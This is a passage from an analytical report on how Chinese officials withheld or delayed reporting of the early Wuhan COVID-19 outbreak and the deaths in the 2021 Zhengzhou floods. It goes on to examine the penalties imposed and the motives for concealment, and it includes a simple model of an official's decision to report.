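At about 13:30 that day, the police in Wuhan's Wuchang district called Li in. The day before, national television had reported the punishment of eight doctors for "rumor-mongering". An officer and a police auxiliary questioned Li, who said that he had been wrong to post about SARS and would be careful in future. They gave him a written reprimand warning that he would be punished by law if he continued, and he left within about an hour. The commission's investigators found that the officer had signed the document with both his own name and that of a colleague who had not been in the room.

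The police had relied on the laws on infectious disease and public order and on the health commission's announcement of 31 December, which said the disease was not obviously spreading. They were therefore judging a doctor's warning against the city's own statement, while officials were defining cases in a way that made spread hard to detect. Li's message was also partly wrong, because the virus was related to SARS but was not SARS.

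### Forty-one cases

Kang's team found from the national disease control centre's internal bulletins that the centre registered no new cases from local officials from 5 to 17 January. Hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals in Wuhan and elsewhere in China during those days.

At a meeting on 10 January, Wuhan officials told visiting experts that the city had 41 laboratory-confirmed cases and more than 100 suspected ones. The experts asked them to report both groups and to isolate the suspected patients. The next day the city announced only the 41 confirmed cases. This account comes from one doctor who attended, whom Liu identifies by a pseudonym. Hubei's annual political meetings were about to begin, and the city's public figure stayed at 41 until they ended on 16 January.

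A second team of experts from Beijing was in Wuhan from 8 to 16 January to find out whether the disease spread between people. It looked for severe pneumonia among people linked to the market, and so missed milder cases and cases with no link to it. By then more than half a dozen doctors and nurses had caught the virus, according to a later study by the national centre. Local officials told Zeng Guang, an epidemiologist who visited on 9 January, that none of hundreds of close contacts had fallen ill. An anonymous member of one of the teams told the Chinese magazine *Caijing* that local hospitals and health officials had not fully cooperated. When the experts asked the city's health officials to report truthfully, the officials asked whether they were suspected of concealment.

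Li was among the medical workers who fell ill. On 6 January he admitted an 82-year-old patient with an eye complaint, who developed a fever the next day and later tested positive. Li had a fever by 10 January. Most Wuhan hospitals could not test for the virus before 27 January, and Li was not diagnosed until 31 January. He died on 7 February.

Meanwhile, three government laboratories had decoded the genome but not published it: the Wuhan Institute of Virology by 2 January, the national centre by 3 January and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences by 5 January. Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, also had it on 5 January, and warned the National Health Commission that the virus was probably infectious. His centre recommended precautions in public places. He published the sequence on 11 January without official approval, and the health authorities temporarily closed his laboratory the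 next day. The three government laboratories then published their sequences.

### From the teleconference to the lockdown

On 13 January Thailand confirmed a case in a traveller from Wuhan. The next day Ma Xiaowei, who headed the National Health Commission, spoke to provincial health officials in a confidential teleconference. Kang's team obtained a memo of the call from an anonymous source and checked its contents with two other people. According to the memo, Ma called the outbreak the most severe challenge since SARS. It also included a warning that clusters of cases "suggest that human-to-human transmission is possible", and an instruction to every locality to prepare for a pandemic.

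On 15 January the national disease control centre moved to its highest emergency level without telling the public. Provincial health officials received 63 pages of instructions, marked internal, on finding suspected cases, opening fever clinics and protecting staff. On the same day Li Qun, head of the centre's emergency office, told state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low.

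Officials across the country found cases once they looked for them. Wuhan recorded four new cases on 17 January, 17 on the 18th and 136 on the 19th. On 18 January the National Health Commission sent a more senior team to Wuhan under Zhong Nanshan, a lung specialist famous for his part in the SARS response. Zhong had been asking former students in the city's hospitals what they were seeing. On 20 January he said on national television that the virus was spreading from person to person, and Xi Jinping made his first public comments on it. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January. By then officials had reported more than 800 cases and 26 deaths.

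### Not entered, misread, not told

Three different failures run through these weeks, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Cases not entered in the network.** This is the best documented of the three, because several independent sources agree on it and the rules were clear. Yang Gonghuan, a retired health official who helped set up the network, told Myers that the hospitals should of course have reported the cases. Some doctors have said they did not know how to enter a disease that matched nothing on the list, but the category for unexplained pneumonia existed for that purpose, and officials had trained staff to use it. After 3 January, the rules on confirmation did more than doctors' uncertainty to keep cases out.

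Cases outside Wuhan also went unreported or unrecorded. On 12 January the microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung and his team confirmed the virus in six members of one family in Shenzhen, in southern China. He said he told disease control centres at every level, including Beijing, but the six cases did not appear in the national bulletins. Shenzhen recorded its first confirmed case on 19 January. Kang's team therefore left open whether local officials had failed to report cases between 5 and 17 January or national officials had failed to record them.

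Slow testing widened the gap. Hubei officials noted on 10 January that the SARS test kits they were using regularly gave false negatives. According to a report from early March, the average time from first symptoms to confirmed diagnosis was 23.3 days.

Many of the people who saw the data misread it in good faith. Shao Yiming, a virologist at the national centre, said that leaders in Wuhan seem to have expected the outbreak to die out like a local burst of bird flu. Researchers at the centre noticed that the virus used an unusual protein to attach to human cells, and some of them thought it was like MERS, which spreads poorly between people. The absence of new cases reinforced that view.

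The missing entries therefore helped cause this mistake. Officials counted only patients with a link to the market, so hospitals saw no new patients who qualified after it closed, and experts took the flat count as a sign that the virus was not spreading. But doctors in Wuhan were putting on protective gear, and Yang reports that one major hospital broke the rules by running its own tests in early January, concluded that the virus was contagious and tried to tell the authorities. Yuen and Zhang Yongzhen had reached similar views. Yang also describes an official effort to stop anyone, including clinicians, from mentioning SARS in public, which goes beyond an error of judgement.

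The clearest case of health officials keeping what they knew from the public came from 14 to 20 January 2020, when they prepared for a pandemic in private while telling the public the risk was low. During those six days, Wuhan held a banquet for tens of thousands of people, and millions began travelling through the city for the Lunar New Year. By the Associated Press's count, based on internal documents and later estimates, more than 3,000 people caught the virus in that time.

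Some experts defend the delay. Ray Yip, who founded the US disease control agency's office in China, said that officials were doing the right thing, even if they may not have said the right thing, and that 20 January was not unreasonably late. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, warned that false alarms damage health officials' credibility. That is a reason to wait before announcing a pandemic, but it does not justify telling television viewers the risk was low on the day the national centre went to its highest emergency level.

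The World Health Organization (WHO) was also short of information. It publicly praised China's openness throughout January, but according to recordings of its meetings that Kang's team obtained, its staff complained privately in the week of 6 January that they could not judge how easily the virus spread. Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO epidemiologist, spoke of "very minimal information". Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, said officials were passing on news 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. Michael Ryan, who ran the WHO's emergency work, said China was giving the minimum that international law required. The WHO declined to answer questions about the recordings because the Associated Press could not hand them over without exposing its sources. In November 2020 foreign experts still had only limited access to hospital records and raw data in Hubei, although the WHO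 said Chinese officials had assured it that a field visit would go ahead.

The public figures stayed incomplete after the lockdown. On 10 February China announced 2,478 new confirmed cases nationwide, while Hubei's internal report for that day listed 5,918. The gap doesn't show falsification, because the internal figure covered more categories. About 2,345 of Hubei's cases were confirmed, which fits the national figure, and the rest were suspected cases or patients doctors had diagnosed from symptoms and scans. Officials published some of these numbers in other forms, and in mid-February they moved the scan-based diagnoses into the confirmed total. Hubei's internal death count on 7 March was 3,456, while the public count was 2,986. CNN found no evidence in the documents of a deliberate attempt to obscure the findings.

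### Who was responsible

Local officials took nearly all of the blame. By early February the central authorities were removing hundreds of officials in Hubei, and on 13 February the Party secretaries of Hubei and Wuhan, Jiang Chaoliang and Ma Guoqiang, lost their posts. Swaine could find no central official who had been punished, although the National Health Commission had repeated the reassurances from Wuhan. In 2003, by contrast, the health minister and the mayor of Beijing both lost their jobs over SARS.

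The case against the city and province is strong for December 2019. They had the cases, the laboratory results and a duty to report, but the national centre received no report through the proper channel. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on state television in late January that he could disclose information only after receiving authorisation. This was a reasonable defence for not informing the public, because the power to publish information on infectious diseases lay with the National Health Commission, but it does not excuse the city's failure to tell Beijing.

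From 3 January the National Health Commission shared the responsibility. It silenced the laboratories, and its experts accepted the city's definition of a case. By about 5 January it also had three government genome sequences and Zhang Yongzhen's warning. On 19 January local officials and the commission began to prepare their excuses. Local officials announced that they had done good work under the commission's leadership. The commission announced that it had also done good work, but that the main responsibility was local. Both could make these claims because of the system of territorial management.

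The top leadership's role is the hardest to establish. Xi said in a speech on 3 February that he had issued instructions on the virus on 7 January. Ma's teleconference on 14 January was held to pass on instructions from Xi, Premier Li Keqiang and Vice Premier Sun Chunlan, but the memo does not give their content. The Yale political scientist Daniel Mattingly guessed that leaders may have stayed silent to protect social stability before the national political meetings in March. The memo does establish that the silence after 14 January was not caused by Wuhan failing to inform Beijing.

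Swaine argues that there is no clear proof of a deliberate cover-up. He thinks strict criteria, approval at every level, fear of disrupting the holiday and deference by the visiting experts might explain the delay. But he rejects only the charge that officials knowingly hid a deadly and highly contagious outbreak, and he relied almost entirely on open Chinese sources, which he warns the government controls. The evidence does support the lesser charge that officials knew of a serious danger and deliberately played it down.

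*Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*, the white paper the government published in June 2020 to defend its response, says that China published information on the epidemic in a "timely, open and transparent fashion" and released detailed information as early as possible. Parts of the record fit this. Chinese scientists identified the virus within days, compared with months for SARS, and China answered the WHO's first request within two days, reporting 44 cases. Yang agrees that the leadership turned to openness much sooner than in 2003. But Liu found that the white paper never mentions the monitoring system for unexplained pneumonia, so the government has not explained why its main safeguard failed.

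The government published the findings of only one central investigation, the one into Li's case. The National Supervisory Commission opened it on the day he died, amid widespread public anger. The investigators interviewed officials and medical staff and collected more than 240 items of working material. They concluded that Li had not meant to disturb public order, that he had passed on unverified and partly inaccurate information, and that his warning had helped to make people take the epidemic seriously. They called the reprimand improper and the police procedure irregular, and recommended that Wuhan's supervisory authorities have the police withdraw the reprimand.

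Sixth Tone's *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower* (2020) reported that Wuhan's police withdrew the reprimand and apologised within hours. According to Taiwan News, the station's deputy head got a demerit and the officer who had questioned Li got an admonition. Many people in China thought this was too little, and Malaysiakini reported that people online quickly criticised the investigators for merely suggesting that the reprimand be withdrawn.

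The investigators did not examine who had kept the early cases out of the network. They said other authorities would look into the slow responses and neglect of duty that had come to light. They objected to people who called Li a hero who stood up to the system, and pointed out that he was a Party member. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) reads the report as a message that Li belonged to the Party. The investigators also did not ask whether a doctor should have to be right before he warns his colleagues. The reporting immunity in China's 2025 health laws partly addresses that problem.

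### What the delay cost

Myers reported two modelling estimates of the effect of earlier action. In one, by a group that included an expert from Wuhan's disease control centre, strong measures a week earlier would have cut infections by two-thirds. In the other, measures three weeks earlier would have prevented 95 per cent of China's cases. Researchers make such estimates by simulating the epidemic as it happened, then simulating it again with earlier controls and comparing the number of cases.

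The results follow largely from how fast the virus was spreading. If infections triple every week, starting controls one week sooner leaves a third as many cases, or 67 per cent fewer, and starting three weeks sooner leaves one twenty-seventh as many, or 96 per cent fewer. Tripling is realistic, since Kang's team found that infections roughly tripled in the week before the government laboratories published the genome. If the true growth was slower, the reductions would have been smaller.

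These figures describe the effect of earlier controls on movement and contact, and better reporting alone would not have produced those controls. On 2 January, three weeks before the lockdown, officials knew of a few dozen cases and no deaths. Hardly any government would have closed a city of more than ten million people on that evidence, and Yang agrees that a lockdown could not have happened right away. He thinks an open warning about a SARS-like virus would have led people to wear masks and take care, and would have allowed officials to close off particular neighbourhoods. The 95 per cent is therefore best read as an upper limit on what prompt reporting could have achieved, and it covers only cases in China. Yanzhong Huang, a public health specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that even complete openness would have prevented a pandemic.

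The one-week estimate is easier to defend because it moves the controls only to 16 January, two days after Ma told every province to prepare for a pandemic.

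## Zhengzhou, 2021: warnings not acted on and deaths not reported

Zhengzhou's leaders had much clearer information than Wuhan's officials, who could say at first that they did not know what the disease was. By the afternoon of 20 July 2021 the weather service had issued five red rainstorm alerts, the most severe of four colours, and the city had done little in response. People died because of the slow response. After the flood, officials at three levels also kept deaths off the lists they sent to their superiors. This concealment came after most of the harm and distorted the record of it.

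The State Council's investigators described their findings on both failures in an interview that Zhengzhou Daily printed on 22 January 2022. Their team had consulted more than 90,000 documents, made over 100 site visits, questioned about 450 people and taken tip-offs from the public.

### Where people died

The storm stayed over northern Henan on 17 and 18 July, moved south to Zhengzhou on the 19th and 20th, then moved back north. On 20 July the city's national weather station recorded 624.1 millimetres of rain, close to the annual average of 640.8. Between 16:00 and 17:00 it recorded 201.9 millimetres, more than any station in mainland China had ever measured in an hour.

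Zhengzhou administers Gongyi, Xingyang, Xinmi and Dengfeng, four smaller cities in the hills to its west. Of the 380 people who died or went missing, 251 were in these cities, and flash floods and swollen streams swept away 156 of the 251. Houses, roads and bridges built beside and across the gullies held the water back until some gave way and released it in a surge. In the village of Wangzongdian, in Xingyang, a road embankment failed in this way and 23 people died or disappeared. The investigators found that the emergency plan there prescribed unsuitable measures and that the evacuation came too late.

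The other 129 died or disappeared in the main urban area, mostly by drowning. Fourteen of them were passengers on Metro Line 5, where floodwater knocked down a wall at a train depot and poured into the tunnel. According to Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds*, the depot stood in a low-lying spot 30 metres from the approved site. Six more people died in the Jingguang North Road tunnel, where floodwater submerged 247 cars.

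Some of the disaster was beyond any city government's control. Zhengzhou was still working towards drains that could absorb 199 millimetres of rain a day by 2030, less than a third of what fell on 20 July. Meteorologists told Zhengzhou Daily, for its front page of 21 July, that such rain should come less than once in a thousand years. That figure is rough because they extrapolated it from records that began in 1951, but nobody disputes that the storm was exceptional. The investigators said they had tried to separate what nobody could have prevented from what officials had failed to do. Their best evidence of official failure is the timing.

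### The response on 20 July

Chinese cities rank their flood responses from level IV, the lowest, to level I. Zhengzhou was still at level IV on the morning of 20 July, despite emergency meetings at 16:00 on the 19th and 08:30 on the 20th. It went straight to level II at 11:00. The fifth red alert came at 16:01. Officials closed the Jingguang tunnel at 16:16, when water was already surging in, and the city went to level I at 16:30.

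At least 226 people, more than 90 per cent of the dead and missing in the four hill cities, died or disappeared between 13:00 and 15:00, so nothing the city did at 16:30 could have saved them. The rules had required the city to declare level I earlier, when Changzhuang reservoir came into serious danger, but it did not.

But the level mattered less than the orders that went with it. Level II had been in force for two hours when the worst flooding began in the hills, but it changed little for people there. A red alert should have led Zhengzhou to halt public gatherings, close schools and suspend business, measures officials call the "three stops" (三停), but the city ordered none of them. Offices and firms opened as usual, many residents went to work, and people living beside streams in the hills stayed at home. Most of those who died were scattered across the city, going about an ordinary day.

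Zhengzhou Daily also reported that the national flood headquarters opened its own level III response at 20:00 on 20 July and raised it to level II at 03:00 the next morning. National levels are a separate scale, so these times are not directly comparable with Zhengzhou's. But the headquarters' secretary-general, Zhou Xuewen, was also a vice-minister of emergency management, and his ministry went on to lead the investigation. In their interview, the investigators discussed only Zhengzhou's timing.

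### Why leaders discounted the forecasts

The investigators' main explanation is that the city's top leaders wrongly assumed that rain in the north would never be very heavy, and that the danger in Zhengzhou lay in the Yellow River and the reservoirs. They held to this even though a State Council leader and the provincial government had clearly instructed them to prepare. They took no decisive action on 17 and 18 July, and the investigators wrote that a "key period" for preparation became a "blank period".

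The belief had some basis. Northern China has only one or two region-wide rainstorms a year, according to Xinmin Weekly (2021), which reported the Zhengzhou weather bureau's defence of its forecasts. The bureau said that forecasters can often name only the broad area where a violent storm may strike, and that even in the United States 24-hour rainstorm forecasts are only 22 to 23 per cent accurate. DW's Chinese service reported meteorologists' view that the alerts had gone out but the forecasts were wrong about the time, strength and place of the rain. A mayor who shut down a city of ten million people at every forecast of heavy rain would often do so unnecessarily.

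This is a fair defence of the city's caution on 17 and 18 July, when the rain was falling further north, but a weak defence of what happened on the 20th, when the danger was clear without a forecast. The notice that raised the response to level II that morning cited four days of heavy rain, fast-rising rivers and several reservoirs above their flood limits.

That notice also points to a cause that had little to do with anyone's beliefs. Zhengzhou raised its response level because damage was already under way. The investigators found that the city had no working mechanism to trigger a flood response from weather forecasts, and that officials confused forecasts, which describe the weather to come, with warnings, which should tell people what to do about it. Several departments issued warnings separately. The city had four command bodies, for floods, urban flooding, severe weather and landslides,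 and the flood command alone had four offices under it. The investigators said that "everybody managed it" but nobody managed it fully. Some officials were new to their posts and had never been through a major flood or earthquake.

The same low expectations had shaped the city's drains. *A CAST-Based Analysis of the Metro Accident*, which traces the subway deaths to failures of control at each level, argues that city managers would have rejected a drainage system large enough for this storm as a waste of money. Zhengzhou did invest in a "sponge city" programme to help the ground soak up rain, but about 56 per cent of the funds paid for landscaping and planting and 32 per cent for work that served that purpose.

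### Nobody at the command centre

No city leader was in the flood command centre at the worst moment. The Party secretary, the mayor and their colleagues were mostly out visiting danger spots. Some ran into one another, and others got stuck on flooded roads. None of them knew what was happening across the whole city, and they learned of major emergencies late.

The next morning Zhengzhou Daily, the city Party committee's newspaper, presented these journeys as evidence of energetic leadership. It listed visits to a section of the South-to-North Water Diversion canal, the Jialu River, and the Changzhuang and Guojiazui reservoirs, and then to the districts and counties. The list fits the belief that rivers and reservoirs were the main danger. The visits had some use, since water did spill over the dam at Guojiazui, where a road project had blocked the spillway, and officials moved 98,000 people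 out of the way. But they left no senior official watching the hill villages or the subway.

Chinese political custom probably encouraged the leaders to go out. The same front page carried an instruction from Xi Jinping that officials at every level should lead in person from the front. It came too late to influence anyone on the 20th, but it reflects an old expectation, and a mayor who stays in an office during a flood can look absent. The investigators later recommended that top leaders first run the response from the command centre, and that any who leave for a disaster site name someone to take charge in their absence.

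### How the toll rose

Zhengzhou had to report its dead and missing every day. At first the figures rose, as they usually do after a flood. DW reported 25 dead and seven missing on 21 July, and its English service reported at least 33 dead a day later. Caixin's *What the Deadly Zhengzhou Floods Teach Us* (2021) put the official toll at 51 as of 23 July.

Then the city stopped reporting. Mothership (2022), a Singapore news site that summarised the investigators' findings, gives the sequence in the table's middle rows.

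| Date in 2021 | Figure | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 24 to 27 July | No report at all | Zhengzhou, to its superiors |
| More than a week after the flood | 97 | Zhengzhou, to its superiors |
| Two days later | 322 | Zhengzhou, to its superiors |
| 1 August | 339 | Zhengzhou, to its superiors |
| 2 August | 302 dead, 50 missing | Henan, announced to the public |
| 30 September (final) | 398 dead or missing, 380 of them in Zhengzhou | Henan, published in January 2022 |

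Mothership dates the figures of 97 and 322 both to 29 July but also says they were two days apart, so one of its dates is wrong. The rest of the sequence is consistent. The Japan Times reported 292 dead and 47 missing in Zhengzhou when the public toll jumped, which matches the city's total of 339. The 30 September cut-off for the final figure comes from Caixin's *Zhengzhou Officials ‘Deliberately Obstructed’ Reporting of Deaths, Disappearances in Flooding, Report Finds* (2022).

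The public saw only the jump from 99 to 302 in the province's announced toll.

### What the figure of 139 means

The investigators found that officials had concealed 139 cases. City authorities concealed 75 of them, more than half, while county-level governments concealed 49 and townships and urban subdistricts 15. News of a village death normally reaches the city through the township and the county, so lower-level officials had probably reported many of the 75 honestly before the city withheld them. Sixth Tone described the city as putting up barriers in the reporting process to keep the count of missing people low, and ABC 17 News reported that departments in Henan had also supplied false numbers.

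The 139 cases are those that investigators found officials had concealed "at different stages", including any that the city reported a few days later. Subtracting them from the final figure of 380 therefore doesn't give the number of deaths Zhengzhou admitted to. By 1 August the city had reported 339 people, 41 short of the final figure. If no names were removed from the list afterwards, at least 98 of the 139 were already in the city's count when the State Council formed its investigation team on 2 August.

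The 139 concealed cases also explain only part of the early shortfall. The first figure of 97 was 283 below the final one, so it left out at least 144 people for reasons the investigators did not class as concealment. Rescuers had presumably not yet found some of the bodies, and families may not yet have reported everyone missing. Other cases were reported late.

English-language accounts do not clearly separate late reporting from concealment. Bloomberg reported that officials "either concealed or delayed" 139 cases, and the State Council's English summary refers to "up to 139". In the Chinese interview, the investigators accused the city of both, but gave the figure of 139 only for concealment and no total for late reports.

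Hiding these deaths probably did not cause many more, because the flood damage had already happened. It may still have caused some harm, since rescuers have less reason to search for people who are not listed as missing.

### Five deaths at an aluminium plant

On the day of the flood, a river overflowed into a workshop of the Dengfeng Power Group's aluminium alloy company. The water reached molten aluminium in the electrolytic cells and caused an explosion that killed five people. The local township's Party committee and government reported the deaths but gave a false account of the cause. They also broke the rules by compensating the families with subsidies meant for rebuilding after the flood.

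The investigators did not explain the motive in their interview, but the accident rules suggest one. A factory explosion is a work accident even if a flood sets it off, and one that killed five people would have led to a city investigation under Order 493. A drowning in a natural disaster leads to no such inquiry into the employer. Paying the families out of flood money is consistent with passing the workers off as ordinary flood victims. Since the deaths were on record, this would count as a false report rather than concealment.

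An early statement by the Dengfeng government, the level above the township, was also wrong. It said there were no casualties, according to AlCircle's *Dengfeng Power Group's aluminium alloy plant halted operations due to floodwaters*, a trade-press item based on a Reuters report. The officials may have believed this, either because the township had misled them or because they spoke before anyone had counted the casualties.

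### What forced the corrections

Pressure from higher levels of government did the most to get the numbers reported. The investigators found that Zhengzhou reported a large share of its cases only after repeated requests from the central government and two emergency notices from the provincial government. The jump from 97 to 322 followed those demands. It is less clear what first made Beijing and the province suspicious. Four days without a daily report would have been enough, and by then journalists and families were also publicising individual deaths in the subway and the tunnel.

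Residents' doubts took longer to have an effect. Within two days of the flood, people were asking on social media how well the authorities had prepared. Bloomberg describes the suspicion that the city was hiding deaths as a reaction to the sudden jump in the toll, so it cannot have caused the jump, but it did help bring about the investigation. The investigators gave close public attention as one of their reasons for opening an inquiry, and experts quoted by Global Times called a credible investigation an important way to rebuild trust in the local government. The inquiry then found, or prompted the city to report, most of the 41 people not yet in the count.

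The Zhengzhou investigation was the first time the central government had investigated a natural disaster across a whole region in this way. The Ministry of Emergency Management led a team of eleven central bodies, with specialists on weather, water, transport and law, under guidance from the Party's discipline authorities. The Henan provincial government was also a member, and it had an interest in the finding that Zhengzhou had ignored the province's instructions, much as the Tianjin government had a stake in the 2015 inquiry.

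Caixin's *The Zhengzhou Disaster Cover-Up Spotlights a Longstanding Reflex* (2022), an opinion piece, welcomed the inquiry as a step towards openness and called underreporting a systemic practice among local governments. The investigators told reporters that many places shared Zhengzhou's complacency, weak drains and poor link between warnings and responses, but they did not list hidden deaths among the shared faults. Their six recommendations cover the training of officials, responsibility for floods, command structures, numerical triggers for emergency responses, infrastructure and public education, but not the counting of deaths.

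### Arrests and penalties

Several news outlets reported the penalties wrongly. Hirwani (2022), in *Eight officials arrested, 89 disciplined for concealing last year's flood death toll*, confused two groups of people and two kinds of wrongdoing. The eight people police arrested were company staff, though Mothership also called them officials. They included Wei Ping'an, who ran the design project for the subway depot at Zhengzhou Metro Group, Wang Peng of a Beijing design institute that worked on Line 5, and Guo Wensheng, who ran a construction firm's project on the South Fourth Ring Road. Police suspected the eight of causing major accidents through unsafe construction or breaches of safety rules. Nobody accused them of hiding deaths.

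The 89 public employees are a separate group, and Henan's discipline authorities dealt with them. The central discipline commission handled the case of the Party secretary, Xu Liyi, because he was a member of the provincial leadership. The count of 90 in Hou Liqiang (2022), *90 Henan officials punished over flood*, probably includes Xu.

| Who | Post | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Xu Liyi | Party secretary of Zhengzhou | Serious Party warning and demotion in government rank; lost his post |
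| Hou Hong | Mayor | Serious Party warning and demotion in government rank |
| Wu Fumin | Deputy mayor | Dismissed from Party and government posts |
| Li Xi'an and Chen Hongwei | Deputy mayors | Major demerits |
| Ren Ligong | Head of the city's emergency management bureau | Detained for investigation by the discipline authorities |
| Zhao Yunchen | Deputy general manager and chief engineer, Zhengzhou Metro Group | Detained for investigation by the discipline authorities |
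| Sun Hongliang | Deputy section chief, city construction-quality inspectorate | Detained for investigation by the discipline authorities |
| 82 others | City, county and district officials, in fields such as water, transport and traffic policing | Party or government penalties, or a formal admonition |

Some of the 89 received demerits or only an admonition, so Sixth Tone overstated the punishments when it said that all of them lost their jobs or rank. Six days after the findings came out, the city's legislature appointed He Xiong acting mayor, as Hou Liqiang's *Floods spark reshuffle in Zhengzhou* (2022) reported.

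It is unclear whether anyone lost a post for hiding deaths. The central discipline commission faulted Xu for underestimating the risk, preparing badly and mishandling the emergency. It also held him responsible for the "related problems" that the disaster had exposed, which may or may not include the concealed deaths. Henan's announcement accused 86 of the 89 of neglecting their duties, and did not identify the officials behind the 139 concealed cases. An official elsewhere who read these notices would learn that a slow response to a flood can end a career, but not what the penalty is for reporting a false death count.

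## Why officials and firms hold back bad news

Few of the people who kept quiet in Tianjin, Wuhan and Zhengzhou have explained themselves in public, so investigators and scholars have had to infer their motives. Most explanations fall into six categories: blame avoidance, promotion based on meeting targets, stability maintenance, waiting for a superior's permission, collusion for profit, and sincere misjudgement. The cause matters because heavier penalties may frighten an official who is hiding deaths, but they do little to change the behaviour of one who thinks the storm will miss his city.

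### Motives for silence

Officials who want to avoid blame withhold facts that would expose their failures. The concealed deaths in Zhengzhou fit this motive best, because the city had done little after five red alerts and each reported death made its inaction look worse. Territorial management, which makes local officials responsible for what happens in their area, strengthens the motive.

Pan and Chen (2018) point out in *Concealing Corruption* that officials at every level below the top want to hide their own wrongdoing from the superiors who control their careers, but want the truth about their subordinates, whose scandals could ruin them too. A city government might therefore demand honest lists of the dead from its townships and then withhold some of the names itself.

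Promotion by targets can lead officials to misreport even when nothing has gone badly wrong. Superiors score local leaders every year on growth, public order, the environment and other matters. In internal scoring criteria that Pan and Chen examined, for example, economic development was worth 100 of 350 points and social stability 75. An official who misses a "veto" target damages his prospects however well he does on the rest, so he has a reason to falsify a figure that falls on the wrong side of the line. None of the three disasters clearly shows this motive, although the accident grades in Order 493 draw such lines. But James Kung and Shuo Chen (2011), whom Pan and Chen cite, found that during the famine of the Great Leap Forward, provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify grain procurement figures, and that more people died as a result.

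Stability maintenance explains much of what officials in Wuhan told the public and what they withheld. Yang judges that it took priority over openness early in the outbreak. An official who acts on this motive may not be deceiving his superiors, because they also want a calm public.

Officials in Wuhan also waited for permission to speak, which is the reason the mayor gave for his own silence. When each official follows orders and refers the question upward, a danger can grow for days without anyone deciding to hide it. Waiting is also safe, because an official who goes over his superior's head has to defend that choice alone. The need for permission does not explain the slow response in Zhengzhou, where superiors had already told the city to prepare.

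In Tianjin the main motive was profit, both for Ruihai's owners and for the officials they bribed. *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) found that the worker death rate at politically connected Chinese companies was two to three times the rate at unconnected ones. The pattern also held for changes within the same firm, so it does not simply reflect connected firms being in more dangerous trades.

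Fisman and Wang's evidence on inspections bears more directly on hidden information. In years without a fatal accident, connected firms had fewer reported major safety violations than other firms, but in years with one the rates were identical. The most likely explanation is that connections kept violations off the record until a death forced an investigation. They also found a weaker link between connections and deaths in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to be promoted. Targets can therefore work against collusion, even if they tempt officials to adjust the figures.

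### Sincere misjudgement

Some people gave no warning because they did not think there was much danger. They included Zhengzhou's leaders before the storm and many of the experts in Wuhan, who in Yang's view gave too much weight to infection from market animals. Trust in the reporting system may have made them less watchful. In spring 2019 George Gao of the national disease control centre said he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again in China, because the country had a well-established surveillance system.

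People can conceal only what they know, so these mistakes are not concealment. The threat of punishment can change how people act on a danger they have recognised, but it cannot make them recognise one. Better remedies are a second opinion from someone with no stake in the answer, and numerical triggers that raise an alarm whatever the people in charge believe. The disease network's automatic check was such a trigger, but it worked only if hospitals entered their cases.

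Misjudgement is often hard to tell from concealment afterwards, because an official who hid something will usually claim to have misread it. Each can also lead to the other. In Zhengzhou, officials misjudged the storm and then had deaths to hide, while in Wuhan the unreported cases misled the experts.

### A model of the decision to report

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates how someone who recognises a danger might decide to keep quiet. Nobody has measured the real values for officials.

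Reporting costs the official R for certain. R stands for an angry superior, an inquiry, lost business or embarrassment over a false alarm. If he says nothing, there is a chance q that the danger fades by itself and nobody ever asks. If it does not fade, there is a chance p that someone exposes his silence, and he then pays a penalty S. The expected cost of silence is

(1 − q) · p · S

and he stays silent whenever this is less than R. The table takes R as 1 and S as 10.

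| Situation | q | p | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger will probably fade, weak oversight | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Silence |
| Same danger, stronger oversight | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Reporting |
| Earlier, fainter sign, stronger oversight | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.35 | Silence |
| Same faint sign, certain exposure | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.5 | Silence |
| Danger as likely as not, weak oversight | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | Reporting |

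The faint sign in the third and fourth rows is the most worrying case. Most early signs come to nothing, so q is high, and staying silent leaves an official or firm better off even if exposure is certain once the danger becomes real. With p at 0.7, reporting would become the better option only if the penalty rose from 10 to about 29, or if the loss from reporting, R, fell from 1 to just under 0.35. Reporting immunity is meant to reduce R. In practice R is probably also higher for early signs, because a report of something that will probably fade is likely to look like a false alarm.

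The official's calculation also leaves out the victims. If a danger has a 5 per cent chance of becoming real and would then kill 100 people, silence leads to five deaths on average. The expected loss to the official in the third row is 0.35.

Raising S discourages officials from staying silent in the first place, but it can encourage those who have already kept quiet to hide the facts. Suppose the danger has become real and the official has not reported it. He can own up and take a penalty of 60 per cent of S for being late. He can do nothing, with a 0.7 chance of being exposed and receiving the full S. Or he can actively hide the facts, for example by paying off witnesses, which lowers the chance of exposure to 0.4 but adds a certain loss of 3. When S is 10, his expected loss is 6 if he owns up and 7 under either of the other options, so he owns up. When S is 20, his expected loss is 12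 if he owns up, 14 if he does nothing and 11 if he actively hides the facts, so he hides them.

This happens because the penalty for a late confession rises along with the penalty for concealment. If the penalty for a late confession had stayed at 6, confessing would still be the best choice. The Ministry of Emergency Management's fines have the same flaw, because a manager who reports late faces the same range as one who never reports. Inspectors can choose a lower figure within the range for a late report, but the rules don't require them to. The thirty-day window for correcting death tolls is more lenient.

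An official who misjudges the situation uses the wrong value of q. With p at 0.7 and S at 10, an official who puts q at 0.99 when it is really 0.5 estimates the expected penalty for silence at 0.07, when the correct figure is 3.5. Even a penalty ten times heavier would raise his estimate only to 0.7, and he would still say nothing.

Real officials don't calculate this way and can only guess at q and p. The model assumes that one person decides alone, but a city that hides deaths needs many people to keep quiet, any of whom might talk. It also leaves out the income that people like Ruihai's regulators gained from silence, which would make reporting even less attractive.

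### Evidence from official statistics

If officials misreport for the reasons in the model, false figures should be most common where meeting a target is worth the risk and where outsiders are unlikely to notice. Several researchers have looked for these patterns.

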